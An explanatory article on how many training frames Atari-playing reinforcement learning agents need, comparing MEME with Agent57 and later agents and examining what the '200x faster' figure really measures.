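MEME took its novelty bonus from Agent57 with few changes, and the bonus still mattered in these games. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) tested alternatives to it inside MEME. With a bonus that remembered only the current episode, MEME could not solve Montezuma's Revenge. With the paper's own bonus, RECODE, which uses a single long-lasting memory instead of separate short-term and long-term measures, MEME beat human scores in all eight games of a standard hard-exploration set. MEME's more efficient learning was therefore not enough by itself for Montezuma's Revenge, but the bonus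 could be simpler than Agent57's.

MEME's median score after 1 billion frames was about three-fifths of Agent57's after 90 billion, although MEME scored higher in 27 of the 57 games. Part of the gap may come from the shorter training. In Alien, MEME's score doubled between 200 million and 1 billion frames but was still only a third of Agent57's. More frames would not necessarily help in every game, though. In Beam Rider, MEME's score fell from 68,535 to 51,870 over the same period, while Agent57 finished with 283,845.

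Like its predecessors, MEME trained a separate network for each game, so training once on all 57 games to the full budget took 57 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* leaves learning all 57 games with a single network to future research.

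## What the 200-fold figure measures, and whether the trend has continued

The 200-fold saving is the ratio of the 78 billion frames Agent57 needed to beat the human baseline on Skiing, its slowest game, to the 390 million MEME needed on Pitfall!, its slowest. Because these are different games, the ratio is not the saving on any particular game.

### Savings game by game

The reduction was much larger on Skiing itself. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, MEME passed the human baseline there with 721 times fewer frames than Agent57, which puts MEME's figure at about 108 million. On Pitfall!, MEME needed 390 million frames and Agent57 needed between 5 billion and 78 billion, so the reduction was at least 13-fold but less than 200-fold.

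The table shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. The last column gives each reduction as a halving time, which is how many months the required number of frames would have taken to halve if it had fallen steadily over the 29.5 months between the two papers.

| Comparison of Agent57 with MEME | Reduction in frames | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing, the largest gain | 721-fold | 3.1 months |
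| Slowest game of each agent | 200-fold | 3.9 months |
| Average over the 57 games | 63-fold | 4.9 months |
| Median game | 35-fold | 5.8 months |
| Road Runner, the smallest gain | 9-fold | 9.3 months |

If the average of 63 is the ordinary mean of 57 ratios, Skiing alone accounts for about 13 of the 63. The median of 35 is a better guide to a typical game. Road Runner gained the least, probably because Agent57 already learned it quickly. After 1 billion frames, Agent57 scored 25,303 points, more than three times the human score.

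The 200-fold figure is still useful for choosing one frame budget that is enough for every game. That budget has to cover the slowest game, and it fell 200-fold.

The halving times are much weaker evidence. An exponential curve fits any two points exactly, so two agents are not enough to tell whether progress was steady. Both agents came from DeepMind, and MEME is a reworked Agent57. No earlier point exists, because Agent57 was the first agent to pass all 57 games. Extending the 3.9-month rate to December 2026 also gives the absurd result that an agent would pass every game after about 45,000 frames, or 12 minutes of play, which is a tenth of the human tester's practice time.

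### A slower trend in typical scores

Dorner had already measured frame efficiency across many agents and laboratories. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames each agent needed to reach a fixed median score over the 57 games. Dorner then took the best result so far at each publication date and fitted an exponential curve to that series, so periods without progress lower the estimated rate of improvement.

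The number of frames needed to match DQN's median score halved about every 11 months. For the median scores of three stronger DQN successors, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. At those rates, the number of frames needed would fall roughly three- to eightfold in the 29.5 months between Agent57 and MEME, which is less than MEME's smallest gain over Agent57.

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Agent57 was slow even on ordinary games, with fewer than 20 above the human baseline after 1 billion frames. Rainbow beat the human score on 40 games with a fifth of the frames, 200 million, according to Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*. So on typical games, part of MEME's 35-fold gain came from recovering efficiency that Agent57 had given up to solve the hardest games.

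Dorner's measure has the opposite weakness. It uses the median, so it does not reflect progress on the hardest games. The data also end in 2020, and the best result in them dates from 2018.

Between DQN and Agent57, the number of training frames grew 450-fold, doubling about every seven months. Dorner describes this as a rise from 38.6 hours to 47.6 years of game time, but the first figure should be 38.6 days. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more computing.

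Dorner warns that the data are noisy. The curves came from papers with slightly different test procedures, and MuZero's curve was not available. The designers of older agents had mostly aimed for high final scores, and Dorner could not retune those agents to learn quickly. If the trends continued, agents would soon learn to play well almost instantly, which Dorner considers highly implausible.

### Sticky actions and differences between runs

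The 390-million-frame figure comes from the standard, deterministic emulator. MEME's designers also ran the experiment with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, so that memorised sequences fail.

MEME again passed the human baseline on all 57 games, but it needed 505 million frames, 29% more. Its median score after 1 billion frames fell from 1,185% to 1,074%. Agent57's figure of 78 billion frames comes from the standard emulator, so dividing it by 505 million, which gives 154, would compare results from different tests.

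MEME's designers think much of the drop in scores comes from its novelty bonus. The network behind the bonus learns by predicting the agent's actions. With sticky actions, the recorded action is sometimes not the one the emulator carried out, so the network trains on wrong answers. The designers suggest that a version of sticky actions that recorded actions correctly would narrow the gap, but they did not test one.

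The sticky-action result is weakest on Pitfall!. MEME averaged 7,821 ± 16,816 there over five seeds after 1 billion frames, against a human score of 6,464. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, it is more than twice the average, which is close to the maximum possible for five scores of zero or more. One run with about 37,900 points and four averaging about 300 would produce these numbers. So probably only one of the five runs beat the human tester, and that run raised the average above the human score.

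The result on the standard emulator is more secure. The designers repeatedly drew three of the six seeds at random, and the 95% interval for the number of games above the human baseline after 1 billion frames was 57 to 57. If three of the six Pitfall! runs had finished below the human score, one draw in 20 would have contained only those three, and the interval would have reached down to 56. At least four of the six runs must therefore have beaten the human score.

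Counting frames until an agent *first* passes the baseline also introduces a bias, because scores fluctuate during training and a brief lucky rise can end the count early. Dorner names this as a source of error in any study based on training curves. It matters most when an agent hovers near the baseline, as Agent57 did on Skiing. Requiring the agent to stay above the baseline might have raised Agent57's figure well beyond 78 billion frames. MEME's figure is probably less sensitive to this, because its average score in Pitfall! later rose far above the human level.

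### Tuning

MEME's designers chose its settings by testing them on the same eight games that they used to compare its components. These include Skiing and Pitfall!, the two games that determine the 200-fold ratio. The designers then used the same settings for all 57 games. MEME's success on the other 49, particularly Private Eye, is good evidence that the settings also work outside the tuning set.

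The 390 million frames do not include any of this testing. Running one variant of MEME three times on each of the eight games, for 1 billion frames per run, took 24 billion frames. Playing all 57 games once for 390 million frames each would take about 22 billion. Figures in this field normally leave out development, and Agent57's does too. But the omission matters to anyone applying the method to a new problem where experience is hard to collect, unless the settings carry over or a simulator is available for tuning.

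Tuning may also explain part of the gain over Agent57, whose designers were trying to pass the baseline on every game and had little reason to limit the number of frames. Dorner describes how researchers retuned Rainbow for very small frame budgets and made it more than ten times as efficient on a set of 27 games, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame collected. MEME also learns more from each frame than Agent57 did. The published results don't show how many frames a retuned Agent57 would have needed, but tests that removed MEME's components one at a time show that its new methods also contributed.

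### Frames and computing time

MEME's actors play 128 copies of a game at once and generate about 12,970 frames per second. At that speed, 390 million frames take 8.4 hours, and the full 1 billion take just over 21 hours. The learner runs on four of Google's TPUv4 chips, and a fifth chip computes the actors' moves.

Agent57's 78 billion frames took about two weeks if its published speed refers to emulator frames, or a little over three days if it refers to agent steps. MEME therefore took about 40 times less time in the first case and about 10 times less in the second, though on different hardware. These reductions are smaller than the 200-fold reduction in frames because MEME collects experience more slowly and uses more computation per frame. If Agent57's speed refers to emulator frames, MEME also uses each stored sequence about four times as often, so the total number of uses falls only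 about 50-fold. Each use also takes more computation because MEME's network is deeper.

An emulator can produce Atari frames with little computation, so time and hardware may matter more than the number of frames. The frame count matters more when experience is slow or expensive to collect, as with a physical robot.

### Agents since MEME

Several later agents improved on MEME in some respect, but their main published results do not show any of them beating the human baseline on all 57 games in fewer frames.

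| Agent | Frames per game | Sticky actions | Games tested | Games above the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEME (2022) | 200 million | yes | 57 | 54 |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | yes | 57 | 57 |
| LBC (2023) | 1 billion | – | 57 | – |
| BTR with RISE (2025) | 200 million | yes | 57 | 50 |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 200 million | yes | 10 | – |

LBC comes closest to directly challenging the 390-million-frame figure. It trains three policies and blends them when it plays, using a bandit algorithm to learn which blends work best. *Learnable Behavior Control* reports that LBC's mean score after 1 billion frames was 10,078% of the human level, more than twice MEME's, and that it broke the human world record in 24 games. The paper also claims better frame efficiency than MEME. But neither the mean nor the world records show that LBC passed the human baseline on every game, so the claim does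 not replace that figure.

Clark and colleagues instead aimed for strong play on a single desktop computer within a day. They started from Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), a 2024 successor to Rainbow, and added a memory that takes little compute to train. Agents such as R2D2 repeatedly process long sequences of screens during learning. The new method, RISE, uses a fixed image-recognition network to convert each screen once into a short list of numbers, which the agent stores and reuses. In a test on five games, BTR with RISE scored 23% higher than BTR with a conventional memory and trained in 84% less time. The conventional version could look back only 20 steps instead of 160, because a longer memory would have taken more than 300 hours to train.

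After 200 million frames, BTR with RISE beat the human score in 50 games. It fell short in Bowling, H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris, scoring zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. In Stargunner, it scored 686,531, about four times MEME's result.

The comparison by Clark and colleagues is not an independent check on MEME, because it uses the scores that MEME's designers published. In their summary, Clark and colleagues count 51 games on which MEME beat the human score, but the individual scores in the same table give 54, which matches the designers' own count.

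In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on the ten games of Agent57's challenging set, with five runs per game. Wayfarer learns "options", which are skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. One network identifies slowly changing features of the game that the agent can influence, such as its position in a maze. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. It can then choose a whole skill as a single decision, which makes distant places easier to reach.

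In Private Eye, Wayfarer learned a single skill that reached the gun, an important item, within the first 6% of training, or about 12 million frames. Reaching the gun with ordinary actions takes around 600 correct decisions. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer discovered skills for crossing a deadly puddle and jumping over holes, but it never achieved a positive average score. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has done so while playing only one copy of the game at a time. MEME, which plays 128 copies at once, averaged 236 points with sticky actions after the same number of training frames as Wayfarer, still far below the human score.

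Wayfarer's median score over the ten games was 69% of the human level. MEME's published scores for the same games at 200 million frames, also with sticky actions, have a median of about 114%. The scoring methods differ slightly, since Lintunen and Machado average over the last tenth of training and MEME's designers ran separate evaluations. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Wayfarer does not outperform MEME on these games, though it explores some of them in a promising new way.

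Other research uses much smaller budgets. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, which is slightly less than the human tester's two hours of practice. The MEME paper argues that such a tight limit encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore, and probably rules out meaningful learning on the hard-exploration games. Progress on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how many frames an agent needs for all 57 games.

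### General models that play without training on the game

By 2026 researchers were also testing general vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on Atari games. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave such models the rules of 20 games and had them play for 30 seconds at ten actions per second. The emulator paused while a model decided what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the models tested, though newer models had come out by the time the results appeared in November. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the individual game were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first in 14 of those.

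The models were better at recognising objects than at following their movement. Accuracy on short multiple-choice questions about screens from the games ranged from 61% to 100% for recognising objects and their positions, and from 47% to 74% for motion. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently help.

These results cannot extend the series from Agent57 to MEME. Fu and colleagues left out games with sparse feedback, so their set excludes Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. The models also start with written rules and broad knowledge from earlier training, while MEME starts from an untrained network, so counting the frames the models play would leave out most of what they had learned from.
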